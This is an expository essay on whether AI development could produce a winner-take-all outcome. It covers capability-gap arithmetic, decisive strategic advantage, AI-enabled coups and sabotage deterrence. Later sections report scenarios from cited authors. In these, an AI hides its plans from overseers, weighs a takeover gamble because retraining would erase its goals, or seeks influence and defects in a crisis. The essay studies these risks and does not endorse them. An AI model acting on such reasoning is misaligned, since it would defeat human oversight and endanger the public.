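Computing power is harder to copy. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The United States has since tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent American chips to Chinese companies, and Zhipu AI has reportedly delayed its releases as a result. Tom's Hardware reports that China's lag could grow to nine months if distillation becomes harder too.

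### From a lag to a capability gap

The capability gap is the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's at one moment. If the leader's capability doubles every D months and the follower is always where the leader was L months ago, the gap is easy to work out:

1. After t months, the leader's capability is A × 2^(t/D), where A is its starting level.
2. The follower has reached the leader's level from L months earlier, which is A × 2^((t−L)/D).
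3. Dividing the first by the second gives a gap of 2^(L/D).

A leader four months ahead is 1.26 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every 12 months, twice as capable if it doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month. Faster progress widens the capability gap because the leader gains more in the same four months.

The gap grows larger still if capability approaches infinity at a finite date. Suppose a developer's capability is proportional to 1 divided by the number of months left until that developer reaches this point. If the leader has r months left, a follower L months behind has r + L months left, so the leader is (r + L)/r, or 1 + L/r, times as capable. With a four-month lag, this ratio is 1.33 when the leader has a year left, 5 when it has a month left, and 41 when it has a tenth of a month left.

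In the growth model from the economics of research, this curve corresponds to an exponent p of 2. When p is 1.5, each of those gaps is squared, to about 1.8, 25 and 1,700. Self-improvement could open a very large gap well before a physical limit stopped it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore lists a greater chance of a winner-take-all outcome among its dangers.

If AI improves in rounds, the leader is ahead by the number of rounds that fit into its lead time. A four-month lead is less than one round if each takes six months, but four rounds if each takes one month. If each round takes at least a month and at most doubles capability, a leader four months ahead can be at most 16 times as capable as its rival.

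All of these ratios depend on the measure of capability. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of chess programs, which have improved in a roughly straight line on the Elo rating scale. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same progress looks exponential if you measure the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A ratio of 2 might mean twice as many AI workers or the ability to do tasks that take people twice as long, and neither makes the leader twice as powerful.

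### Does the lag stay fixed?

The calculation so far assumes that the lag stays the same while progress accelerates. In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson instead assumed that the lag is a fixed fraction of the doubling time. If the lag is always a third of the doubling time, faster progress doesn't increase the gap.

| Doubling time | Gap with a fixed lag of 4 months | Lag if it shrinks in proportion | Gap with a shrinking lag |
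|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 | 4 months | 1.26 |
| 4 months | 2 | 1.3 months | 1.26 |
| 1 month | 16 | 10 days | 1.26 |

The same is true of growth towards infinity. If the lag is always a third of the time left before the curve becomes vertical, the gap stays at a ratio of 1.33 however close the leader gets to that point.

If the lag is fixed, the follower speeds up four months after the leader, but if it shrinks in proportion, both speed up at the same time. Which assumption fits better depends largely on whether rivals can use the leader's AI in their own research. If a company sells its best AI system for research to everyone, or publishes the method behind it, the field can accelerate together. If it keeps the system for its own staff, rivals have to build something similar first.

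Some delays could shrink along with the doubling time, because AI can help a follower write code, read research and copy a method, just as it helps the leader. But a new data centre still takes many months to build, and faster software progress doesn't make export controls expire sooner.

The advantage in computing power is difficult to classify. IFP's 13 months is a sixteenfold ratio converted into time at today's pace of progress. If progress were ten times as fast, the same ratio would equal 1.3 months, as Hanson's assumption implies. But the leader can also use its extra chips to run more AI researchers. If λ, the growth model's allowance for duplicated work, is 0.5, sixteen times the computing power makes software improve four times as fast from the same starting point. After a year, a rival that learned nothing from the leader would be where the leader was after three months. It would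 be nine months behind, and the lag would keep growing.

The record since 2023 doesn't show which assumption is better. The first Chinese model to surpass GPT-4 appeared in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4. Progress on Epoch AI's index has since become at least twice as fast, and recent estimates of China's lag are around half as long. Hanson's assumption predicts this, but the earlier lag may also have been longer because GPT-4 was unusually far ahead of its time and Chinese developers had only recently started competing. Since late 2024, the index has risen at a nearly steady rate, so both assumptions predict a steady lag over that period. Testing them would require an acceleration at the leading companies and good data on when their rivals accelerated too.

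### What happens at a ceiling

A fixed lag produces a large gap only while the leader keeps improving. Suppose both projects double their capability every month, the follower is four months behind, and no system can exceed 1,024 times the leader's present level. The leader reaches this ceiling after ten months, when the follower is at 64 times the leader's present level, so the leader is 16 times as capable. That ratio falls to 8, 4 and 2 over the next three months, and the follower catches up in the fourth.

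Faster growth makes the largest capability gap bigger but doesn't make the lead last longer. If capability doubled every two weeks, the leader would become about 400 times as capable as the follower, but the follower would still catch up four months after the leader stopped improving. A temporary gap this large could matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on whether the leader can use those months to gain control over its rivals.

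The follower also has to be able to reach the ceiling. If the ceiling depends on how many chips a company owns, the leader could stay ahead for as long as it owns more.

### Kokotajlo's argument about smooth takeoff

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued in a blog post that a smooth takeoff could still give one project a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom uses this term for a lead large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination if it chooses. Kokotajlo's argument runs roughly as follows:

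1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a country with technology 30 years ahead of everyone else's might have been able to conquer the world.
2. Progress during a takeoff could be 10 to 100 times as fast, so 30 years of progress would take between 0.3 and 3 years.
3. Technology companies quite often have leads of that length today.
4. A project that kept such a lead through the takeoff could therefore gain a decisive strategic advantage without any sudden jump.

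He gave several reasons to think a leader could keep its lead. It could use its discoveries itself instead of selling them, and its success would attract talented people and investors. Spies would also have less time in a fast takeoff, perhaps a few months to get secrets out of one company, compared with the decades they had to learn from a whole economy during the Industrial Revolution.

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that the lag stays roughly fixed. One-year leads may be common because progress is slow enough that a year's delay does the follower little harm. If progress became ten times as fast, rivals would have much more reason to copy quickly, and better tools for doing so. A one-year lead might then be as rare as a ten-year lead is now. A company that keeps its discoveries secret by refusing to sell its best AI also gives up revenue that it may need for chips,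 and a rival that does sell could outspend it.

Kokotajlo later reviewed his own post and wrote that one of its key arguments had an important flaw. He offered an improved version of the argument, but advised against including the post in a selection of the year's best posts.

Today's leads provide a rough check on his third step. China's lag of six to nine months, or 0.5 to 0.75 years, is within his range. A typical model tops Epoch AI's index for seven weeks, or 0.13 years, which is well below it. So his argument currently applies better to a contest between countries than to one between the leading American companies, unless one of those companies has a much better model that it hasn't released. His range is also wide. A lead of 0.5 years would be enough only if progress became about 60 times as fast, so that half a year brought as much progress as 30 years would at the earlier pace.

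### Spending a lead on safety

A leader can also use its lead to slow down. Amodei has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their companies are ahead of China's, because otherwise Chinese projects will overtake them. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead a slowdown would require, and none had a clear answer.

The calculation depends on the same assumption about lags. Suppose capability doubles every month and the leader stops for three months to test its systems. If it began with a four-month lead, it is still one month ahead, though it is now only twice as capable as its rival instead of 16 times. But if its lead had already shrunk to ten days, it ends up about 80 days behind, and its rival is roughly six times as capable. A fixed lag makes dominance by one project more likely, but it also gives that project more time to be careful.

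A ten-day lead might be more useful than it sounds if AI systems also do the safety research. If they work twelve times as fast, they can do four months' work in that time. Other parts of safety work, such as watching how a system behaves when millions of people use it, can't go much faster.

Slowing down may also reduce a lead by less than these figures suggest, because a rival that relies on copying slows down too. ChinaTalk gives an example in which learning from American models saves Chinese companies six months. If American companies wait an extra six months before releasing each model, Chinese companies lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the balance may hardly change. This works best if the Americans keep developing AI and delay only the releases. If they slow development itself, for example by limiting computing power, ChinaTalk predicts that they would lose a good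 part of their lead, though probably not all of it.

### When do followers overtake?

A follower can close a gap by copying the leader, but it needs something more to get ahead. Research on competition between firms suggests how followers overtake leaders. In *Competition, Shifting Leadership, and Industry Progress*, Denrell and Fang use a simple computer model in which firms improve by copying whichever firm is best. In one version, 100 firms each have 100 practices, and each practice has ten options, only one of which is right. A firm's performance is the number of practices it gets right.

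They find that the industry makes more progress if the firms start at similar levels. The leader then keeps changing, so firms copy good practices from several leaders. If one firm starts far ahead, everyone copies that firm, including its mistakes. The industry loses good ideas that only the weaker firms had, and the firms end up much alike.

The size of the starting gap affects a follower's chance of overtaking the leader by copying it. Suppose one firm has 20 practices right and its follower has 19, with four in common. If the follower copies half of the leader's practices, chosen at random, it has a 36% chance of moving ahead, because it may pick up what the leader does well and keep the good practices that the leader lacks. If the leader has 40 right and the follower has 10, again with four in common, the chance is less than one in a million.

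The model leaves out a great deal. Its firms never invent anything, and the best firm stands still while the others catch up. In a real race, a follower can overtake the leader by doing its own research or buying more chips. Denrell and Fang also mention models of patent races in which firms that fall too far behind give up. AI companies might do the same if their investors lost hope.

Still, the results resemble what has happened in AI. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are close together and have taken turns at the top of Epoch AI's index. Chinese companies are further behind and have never led it. Their shortage of computing power could explain this on its own, but relying heavily on distillation probably makes overtaking harder too. A company that learns mainly from Claude's answers will tend to approach Claude's level and have little that Anthropic doesn't already have.

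Faster progress could also stop the top American companies from taking turns in the lead. If capability doubles every year, a company seven weeks behind the leader has a system about 90% as capable. If capability doubled every month and the lag stayed at seven weeks, its system would be only a third as capable.

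## Does a large capability lead let one actor take everything?

To take everything, a company three times as capable as its nearest rival would still have to turn its better AI into control over other people, companies and governments. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control matters such as taxes and territory. It could be a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. Bostrom argued that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could create a singleton by using its superior technology to stop everyone else from catching up.

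In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he called this lead a decisive strategic advantage. Its holder could dominate the world but might choose not to. To get from a capability lead to a winner-take-all outcome, an actor has to meet five conditions:

1. Its lead is large, in the abilities that matter for gaining control.
2. The lead lasts long enough to use.
3. It can turn capability into physical or political power.
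4. It wants to take control.
5. Its rivals can't stop it by fighting back, refusing to cooperate or threatening retaliation.

Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* counts an actor's willingness to use an option as part of its advantage, because an option it would never use is worth little to it. For example, a terrorist group might use a bioweapon that kills 99% of people and spares a few who are immune, but a democracy wouldn't. This is a sensible way to judge weapons, but it can hide the danger from a government that could use one and doesn't want to, since its leaders may change.

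The lead an actor needs depends on the resources it starts with. Readers of *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014) discussed a team with a billion-dollar budget, which might need a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano pointed out that even this gain would give the team only a modest fraction of total output, and that a thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. Another reader objected that the team could capture something smaller than the whole economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano thought it more likely that someone would seize a dominant firm's assets by force.

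Christiano is less sceptical about countries. In a remark that Kokotajlo quotes in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he agrees that a major power might pull ahead technologically and eventually be able to "win a war handily".

### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also become dominant without using military force. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether the leader in AI could come to account for almost the whole world economy. Under ordinary growth the leader couldn't, because economies that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same relative size.

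Forethought thinks this could change once AI and robots can do all work, mental and physical. A country could then spend its output on more machine labour, which would produce more output, so growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. (Most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much, as Forethought acknowledges.) The equation is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The economy that starts out larger always grows faster, and its share rises towards 100%.

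If all other countries trade with one another, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow them. The United States, for example, produces about a quarter of world output. The other countries, trading together, would grow like a single economy three times its size, and therefore faster than the United States.

Just over half isn't much use, though. Suppose the leader neither trades nor shares technology with the rest of the world, and its economy takes a year to double the first time. Suppose also that no economy can double in less than some minimum time, because factories and power stations take time to build.

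1. If the leader starts with a share a of world output and everyone else forms a bloc with share b, the equation has the bloc reaching the leader's starting size after 2(a/b − 1) years. With shares of 60% and 40%, that is one year.
2. From then on, the bloc repeats the leader's path with this lag.
3. Once both are doubling in the minimum time D, the leader is 2^(lag/D) times as large as the bloc, and the shares stop changing.

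| Leader's starting share | Lag of the rest | Final share if D is 1 year | D is 6 months | D is 3 months | D is 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1 month | 51% | 53% | 56% | 66% |
| 60% | 1 year | 67% | 80% | 94% | 99.98% |
| 70% | 2.7 years | 86% | 98% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |

Slow construction can therefore let followers keep a substantial share. Forethought guesses that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AI can do all human work. At that pace, a leader with a 60% share would end up with only 67%. But Forethought also finds it plausible that the best possible technology would double an economy in weeks, which would give the same leader nearly everything.

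Forethought notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and that a similar gain would put the United States at about 70%. The gain has to apply to the ratio between the country's output and everyone else's, because eight times the US share of 25% would be 200%. That ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 73%. The result depends on the starting date used for Britain's rise. The historian Angus Maddison put Britain at about 3% of world output in 1700 and 9% in 1870. A gain of that size would take the United States to 52%, a slight advantage over the rest of the world.

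Its position in computing power is stronger. As Mowshowitz observes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, if AI can do most work, a country's computing power will matter to its economy much as labour does now. Five American companies already own 71% of the world's AI computing power.

Forethought's greatest doubt about whether the United States could outgrow the rest of the world is that other countries might copy its technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. An AI might, for instance, teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, leaving Germany with both the robots and the knowledge of how to make them. The American government would have to block many such sales for the country to outgrow the world, but its current policy favors them. The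 White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) says the administration is establishing global dominance "through technology exports".

A reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought that copying would get much harder once AI did all the research, because no human would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team. The reader argued that, with a long enough head start, even a small nation could outgrow everyone else, provided that nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The point about research secrets is fair, but anyone who buys a robot can still try to copy it by taking it apart.

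Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. In the most likely version, the United States and its allies, which already produce more than half of world output, try to outgrow authoritarian countries as a bloc. But success could divide the bloc. If 51 of 100 equal actors outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could outgrow the remaining 25. A shared ideology might prevent this, and a single country's government could stop its own regions from breaking away.

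A company would find this route much harder. Forethought imagines one that owns $1 trillion of physical capital in a world with $400 trillion. If its capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. If it doubled every year, the company would need almost nine years to pass $400 trillion, even if no one else's capital grew.

A leader would also lose its economic advantage if technology reached a ceiling and followers caught up. Forethought suggests that a leader could keep its advantage by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that produced 90% of world output and claimed 90% of the solar system would keep its 90% share after others matched its technology. It is unclear whether it could claim more than its share of output, because other countries would have good reason to resist.

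### Can the leader do without suppliers?

Hanson's argument from interdependence is strongest against a company that tries to gain power by growing, because several of its suppliers could cripple it by refusing to sell to it.

Forethought replies that a country with more than half of world output could survive a break in trade. If the break reduced everyone's output to a third, the country would still have more than half of what remained. It could also threaten to stop trading to get better terms. A government might accept a few weeks of hardship if its economy was about to double every month, but learning to build ASML's chip-making machines from nothing could take years.

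Yudkowsky expected a sufficiently capable AI to make what it needs instead of relying on the existing economy. In his best-known example, an AI works out how proteins fold and emails DNA designs to a laboratory that makes them to order. Someone mixes the products to form tiny machines, which the AI can use to build better machines. The AI has to buy only a few cheap things.

AI programs have since become very good at predicting protein structures, but nobody has used them to build a molecular factory. This is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky, because those programs are narrow and he imagined a mind far beyond any human scientist. The disagreement is largely about how much an AI could learn by thinking alone. If useful machines need thousands of physical experiments, the AI needs laboratories, materials and time, and other people can see what it is doing. Pimpale reports a similar objection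 to the idea of sudden superweapons, which may need a lot of power, testing and work to fit them into an existing army.

Both men could be right about different periods. An AI that runs on purchased chips depends on the people who make them. Once robots can build chips, power stations and more robots without human help, the AI no longer depends on those people, and everyone else loses much of the protection that dependence gave them.

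### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that experts and officials often compare those years with the possible arrival of superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every field. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that those who have superintelligence will "wield complete dominance over those who don't". The bomb was thousands of years ahead of the earlier trend in explosive power, but the United States didn't conquer the world or even stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb.

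One explanation is restraint. Scott Alexander writes in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the United States could have attacked, as the mathematician John von Neumann wanted, and won automatically, but held back "because we weren't psychos". Some senior officers did argue for a preventive war, but according to Pimpale the idea never went beyond a strategy exercise.

But the United States probably could not have won so easily. It had 2 atomic bombs at the end of 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, according to its own declassified figures. In 1948 only about thirty of its bombers could carry them. In 1949 a committee of American officers led by Hubert Harmon studied a planned attack on seventy Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to kill about 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry, but did not expect the attack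 alone to make the Soviet Union surrender.

The Soviet Union had recently survived a war that killed about 27 million of its people. A reader of *Superintelligence 7* made a similar argument, adding that Stalin would probably have responded to a nuclear attack by overrunning the rest of Europe. For most of its nuclear monopoly, then, the United States lacked the means to turn its lead into control.

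Restraint explains more of why the United States did not exploit its nuclear lead in the early 1950s. By 1953 it had over a thousand nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union could probably deliver few to American cities. Eisenhower rejected nuclear war because "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets". But Soviet armies could also have reached his allies in Europe, so it is hard to tell how much he was moved by conscience and how much by caution.

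The bomb also gave the United States a lead in only one capability. A reader of Kokotajlo's review distinguishes a "tall" advantage, in a single important capability, from a "broad" one across many. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, meant a broad one when he claimed that a great power with everything thirty years ahead of its time could have conquered the world. He points out that a single warship of a new type could sometimes beat a whole fleet of the old type. Superior AI might give its owner a broad lead, because the same system could design weapons, plan campaigns and break into computers, though building the weapons would still take time.

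A smaller technological lead can also win its holder much more power than the bomb did. Cortés, and later Pizarro, each brought down a large American empire with a few hundred Spaniards. Readers of *Superintelligence 7* disagreed about whether to call this a decisive advantage, because the Spaniards also relied on disease, captured leaders and large numbers of local allies, who wrongly expected to do well afterwards.

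Unlike the United States in 1945, a country leading in AI today would face main rivals that have nuclear weapons. According to Pimpale, nuclear deterrence requires that after a first strike, the victim's leaders are alive and willing to respond, some of their weapons survive, and those weapons can do unacceptable harm. An attacker with superior AI might undermine these conditions by finding hidden submarines, disabling the chain of command or shooting down missiles.

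A strike meant to disarm a rival would have to be almost perfect. If the rival has 300 launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently, the chance that none survives is only about 5%. To raise that to 90%, the attacker would need a 99.96% chance against each launcher. Defences could stop some of the missiles fired from surviving launchers, but no government could test such a plan in full before relying on it.

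### Taking over one country from inside

A small group could take control of a powerful country instead of fighting it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, assess the risk that a few people, or even one person, could use advanced AI to do this. They think that the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that established democracies would also be at risk.

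*AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the report, points out that even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants. Suppose a coup needs twenty people in key positions, each with a 90% chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty agree is only 12%. If obedient AI systems take over eighteen of the positions, the chance rises to 81%. Real officials watch one another, so they may all refuse or all give in, but needing fewer people still removes some of the ways a coup can fail.

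Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors. The head of a state or company could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to one person. Somebody could build secret loyalties into AI systems that an army or government then buys without knowing about the loyalties. A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is better than any human expert at designing weapons, planning or attacking computers.

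Only exclusive access to advanced AI requires a lead over other developers. A president could command an army of obedient machines even if five companies sold equally good ones. Secret loyalties in AI systems depend more on market share, because a hidden instruction is most useful to a plotter whose systems run much of the government.

In Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, Davidson describes three ways this could happen. Plotters could turn existing armed forces against the government, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances. Building a private force requires factories and secrecy. Pimpale's example is an AI laboratory's hidden drone swarm, which is useful only while the state doesn't know about it. The other two methods require much less construction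 because the state already has the weapons and offices.

In his review, Kokotajlo pictures a corporation taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some "skullduggery", rather than going to war with it. He usually imagines that an AI has already taken over the corporation.

Such a regime might also last longer than earlier dictatorships. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues that rulers and the rich have always needed other people's labour, and that a country's military power has depended on its population. Capable AI and robots could end both dependencies, leaving a ruler with little reason to share wealth or tolerate elections. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely extreme. Nobody has yet attempted an AI-enabled coup, so there is no record to check either argument against.

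Controlling one country falls well short of controlling the world. A plotter who took over the United States would have a quarter of world output and still face nuclear-armed rivals. Forethought suggests, however, that coup leaders could impose the coordination a country needs to outgrow the rest of the world, for instance by banning profitable sales that spread technology. They might also lose the allies whose output would have put them above half of the world's total.

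### Alliances and sabotage

Followers can join forces against a leader. OpenAI uses more computing power than any other leading American developer, but Google DeepMind and Anthropic together use about 1.6 times as much as OpenAI. China, however, has only about a sixteenth of American computing power, and it couldn't balance the United States by joining with other countries unless those countries had far more chips than they do now.

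Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that coalitions to share AI research would be harder to organise than embargoes, because research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He later found that public research helps followers more than he had assumed. If a project makes only 10% of its discoveries itself and gets the rest from public research, its lead in calendar time shrinks sharply as the whole field speeds up. He still thinks a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage.

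Rivals could also try to break the leader's AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state's very powerful AI would endanger its rivals, or everyone if the state lost control of it, so rivals have reason to threaten sabotage, from secret interference with training to physical attacks on data centres. Expecting sabotage if it tries for a monopoly, each state gives up the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the world is already approaching this situation.

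Their proposal is partly convincing today. A large data centre takes years to build and is hard to hide from satellites, and Pimpale considers current AI projects quite vulnerable to both cyber and physical attack. A threat doesn't have to be certain to make a government reconsider a project that costs hundreds of billions of dollars.

It is much less clear when a state should carry out the threat. Nuclear retaliation follows an obvious attack, but sabotage has to come before the dangerous AI exists, or at least before anyone uses it. Companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, and an intelligence explosion driven by software might need no new buildings. A rival could therefore attack too late, or attack a harmless project because of a rumour.

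Sabotage may also only delay a rival's project. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010 and delayed the country's nuclear programme without ending it. An AI developer can keep copies of its models in several places, so an attack on one data centre destroys computing power but not what the developer has learned. Stronger attacks do more damage but risk a war between nuclear powers. A state that expects sabotage also has good reason to hide its project, spread it out or speed it up.

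Nuclear deterrence is another difficulty for the proposal. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post that presents the proposal's main ideas, says that a monopoly on power probably requires overcoming mutual assured destruction, "a high bar". Rivals have less need to risk a war over data centres if no AI can do that, but if one can, they have to act before it is ready, when they are least certain what it will be able to do.

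### The owners or the AI

The winner could be the people who own the leading AI or the AI itself, which might pursue goals its developers never intended. If the AI has to overcome its developers too, the size of the lead it needs changes.

| Condition | The owners win | The AI wins |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the lead | Large compared with rival developers and states | Also large compared with its owners, who can switch it off |
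| Time | Until rivals catch up | Until its owners notice or replace it with a newer model |
| Means | Money, property and legal authority from the start | What people give it, and what it can steal or persuade them to hand over |
| Will | Limited by fear, conscience, law and disagreement | Depends on the goals its training produced |
| Opposition | Other states, courts, employees, possibly the AI | All of these and its owners, unless other AI systems help it |

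The second and third conditions are harder for an AI to meet at first, because it owns nothing and may have to hide its plans from people who examine it every day. Allies could solve part of this problem. In the discussion of Cortés, Kokotajlo suggested that an AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with an AI advising one of them and somehow in charge at the end.

An AI might be more willing than a government to exploit a large lead. Walker, in *Superintelligent takeover*, a summary of Bostrom's argument, says that human considerations kept the United States from exploiting its nuclear lead and that an AI might face few such barriers. Another reader of *Superintelligence 7* described a gamble with an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed. The American government would probably have refused it because it already had a lot to lose. An AI that expects its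 developers to retrain it and erase its goals may have almost nothing to lose by its own standards, so even a 10% chance of ruling the world could look attractive. An AI that has modest goals or cares about obeying the law would have no reason to gamble.

People could also lose control gradually to many AI systems, none of which wins everything. But if an AI's owners do win everything, their success could lead directly to the AI taking power itself. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* grants that if the AI handed power to the coup's human leader, that would be evidence that it obeys people. The commenter still thinks attempting a coup would make it much easier for an AI with other goals to seize power, because the plotters would have to trust it with the takeover and couldn't easily use people to control it. If the AI turned out not to be loyal to them, they would already have replaced the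 soldiers and officials who might have refused its orders.

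## Does gradual emergence narrow the range of outcomes?

Many people expect gradual emergence to rule out the most extreme outcomes. If AI arrives through many improvements over many years, developers and users can notice errors in time to correct them. Power stays divided, so one company's mistake doesn't affect everyone. Courts, schools and regulators have years to adapt. Actors with different values all influence the result, so no single set of values determines it.

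Gradual emergence can make errors much easier to correct. Suppose people need six months to notice and fix a fault in an AI system. If capability doubles every year, the newest systems will be about 1.4 times as capable by the time the fix is ready. If it doubles every month, they will be 64 times as capable, and the fix may no longer work on them. Dividing power also diversifies the risk from bad values, as in the variance formula.

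The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give a detailed version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can control, and they reject the idea that it is something like a separate species. The label doesn't mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecast on treating invention, product development and adoption as separate stages. In Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, the invention is the language model and the product is a code editor that uses one. Adoption begins as individuals make simple apps, and continues as people change their habits to take advantage of the product. A laboratory can release a better model every few months, but a hospital has to retrain staff and satisfy regulators before using it. Narayanan and Kapoor think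 that adoption in safety-critical work lags decades behind what the technology can do. They favor preparing for disasters mainly by making society more resilient, and they warn that drastic measures against superintelligence could do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

This is convincing for hospitals and courts. But the blogger oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that a technology can take effect gradually and still be unlike earlier ones. Slow adoption by customers also does little to limit what happens inside an AI company, which can use a new model in its own research the day it is ready. An AI system can also do harm before it has any customers, as several did during tests in 2026.

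### Failure without a takeover

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is one of the best-known accounts of how gradual progress could go wrong. He says that AI catastrophe probably won't involve one powerful system taking its creators by surprise, and he describes two other ways that people could lose control.

In one scenario, AI makes it much easier to achieve goals people can measure. A police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them. A company can raise profits by making better products or by manipulating its customers. People already face this problem, but AI can try far more strategies, including ones nobody would have thought of.

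To see when this becomes dangerous, suppose each strategy's measured score is its real benefit plus a bonus for gaming the measure. The benefit and the bonus are independent and follow bell curves around zero, but the bonus varies three times as much.

1. On average, the best-scoring of ten strategies has 0.5 points of real benefit and 4.4 points of gaming.
2. With a thousand strategies to choose from, the best has 1.0 points of real benefit and 9.2 points of gaming.
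3. If gaming is harmless, people are still better off with the larger search.
4. If each point of gaming does a fifth of a point of harm, the net result is −0.4 with ten strategies and −0.8 with a thousand.

In Christiano's story, imperfect measures cause a catastrophe only if gaming them does real damage and people can't keep improving them. He expects the improvements to continue for a while, until the system becomes too complicated for human reasoning. Most people may never agree that things have gone wrong, partly because many of them really will be getting richer.

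In his other story, developers train AI by searching through huge numbers of patterns of behaviour and keeping those that perform well. A system that seeks influence for its own sake will also perform well, because doing its job is a good way to gain influence. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would do so by default.

Influence-seeking systems behave well as long as that benefits them. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes a few automated systems to fail, and their failure disrupts others. The influence-seeking systems stop cooperating once they have more to gain from the chaos than from behaving well. In a quieter version, a general issues an order and nobody carries it out.

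This story undermines the hope that people will learn from small errors. Christiano points out that if companies are good at fixing small failures, there may be no medium-sized ones to warn them about the system as a whole. He still thinks slower progress is safer, but he worries even about a transition that takes several years. If takeoff is fast enough, he expects much the same problems to arise inside one laboratory.

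### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a failure that doesn't require any AI to seek power. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well for two reasons, both of which AI could weaken. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human labor, which creates an incentive to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content.

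1. *Economy.* AI does more and more jobs better and more cheaply, and firms that keep human workers lose business to firms that don't. About 60% of American output now goes to pay for labour. As that share falls, people have less influence as customers as well as workers.
2. *State.* Governments get more of their revenue from AI companies and less from workers' taxes. Automated police and armies have no soldiers who might refuse an order, so governments have less reason to listen to their citizens.
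3. *Culture.* In the past, an idea that badly harmed its believers tended to die out with them. If AI systems can create ideas and pass them on to one another, a harmful idea no longer needs healthy human believers to survive.
4. *Feedback.* Companies that profit from replacing people use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the next replacement easier.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. If output grows tenfold while labour's share falls from 60% to 12%, workers are relatively disempowered even though their total income doubles. In absolute disempowerment, people compete with AI for land and energy, lose, and struggle to meet basic needs.

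The concentration index, H, doesn't measure whether people or AIs control the world's resources. If a thousand AI-run companies each had a thousandth of those resources, people would have nothing, but H would be 0.001, about as far from a winner-take-all outcome as possible.

The paper's best historical evidence comes from rentier states, which live mainly off oil or similar income and often pay less attention to their citizens. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told Wiblin that Western states have treated people well because they needed them: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Norway is an obvious counterexample, since it has enormous oil income and is still a healthy democracy. But it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and it still taxes its citizens and needs their work. This suggests that good institutions can survive when a state comes to depend less on its people,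 but we can't infer from Norway what would happen if a state didn't need them at all.

If AI produces enormous wealth, governments could tax it and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then rely for everything on a state that no longer relied on them. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment.

### How likely is it?

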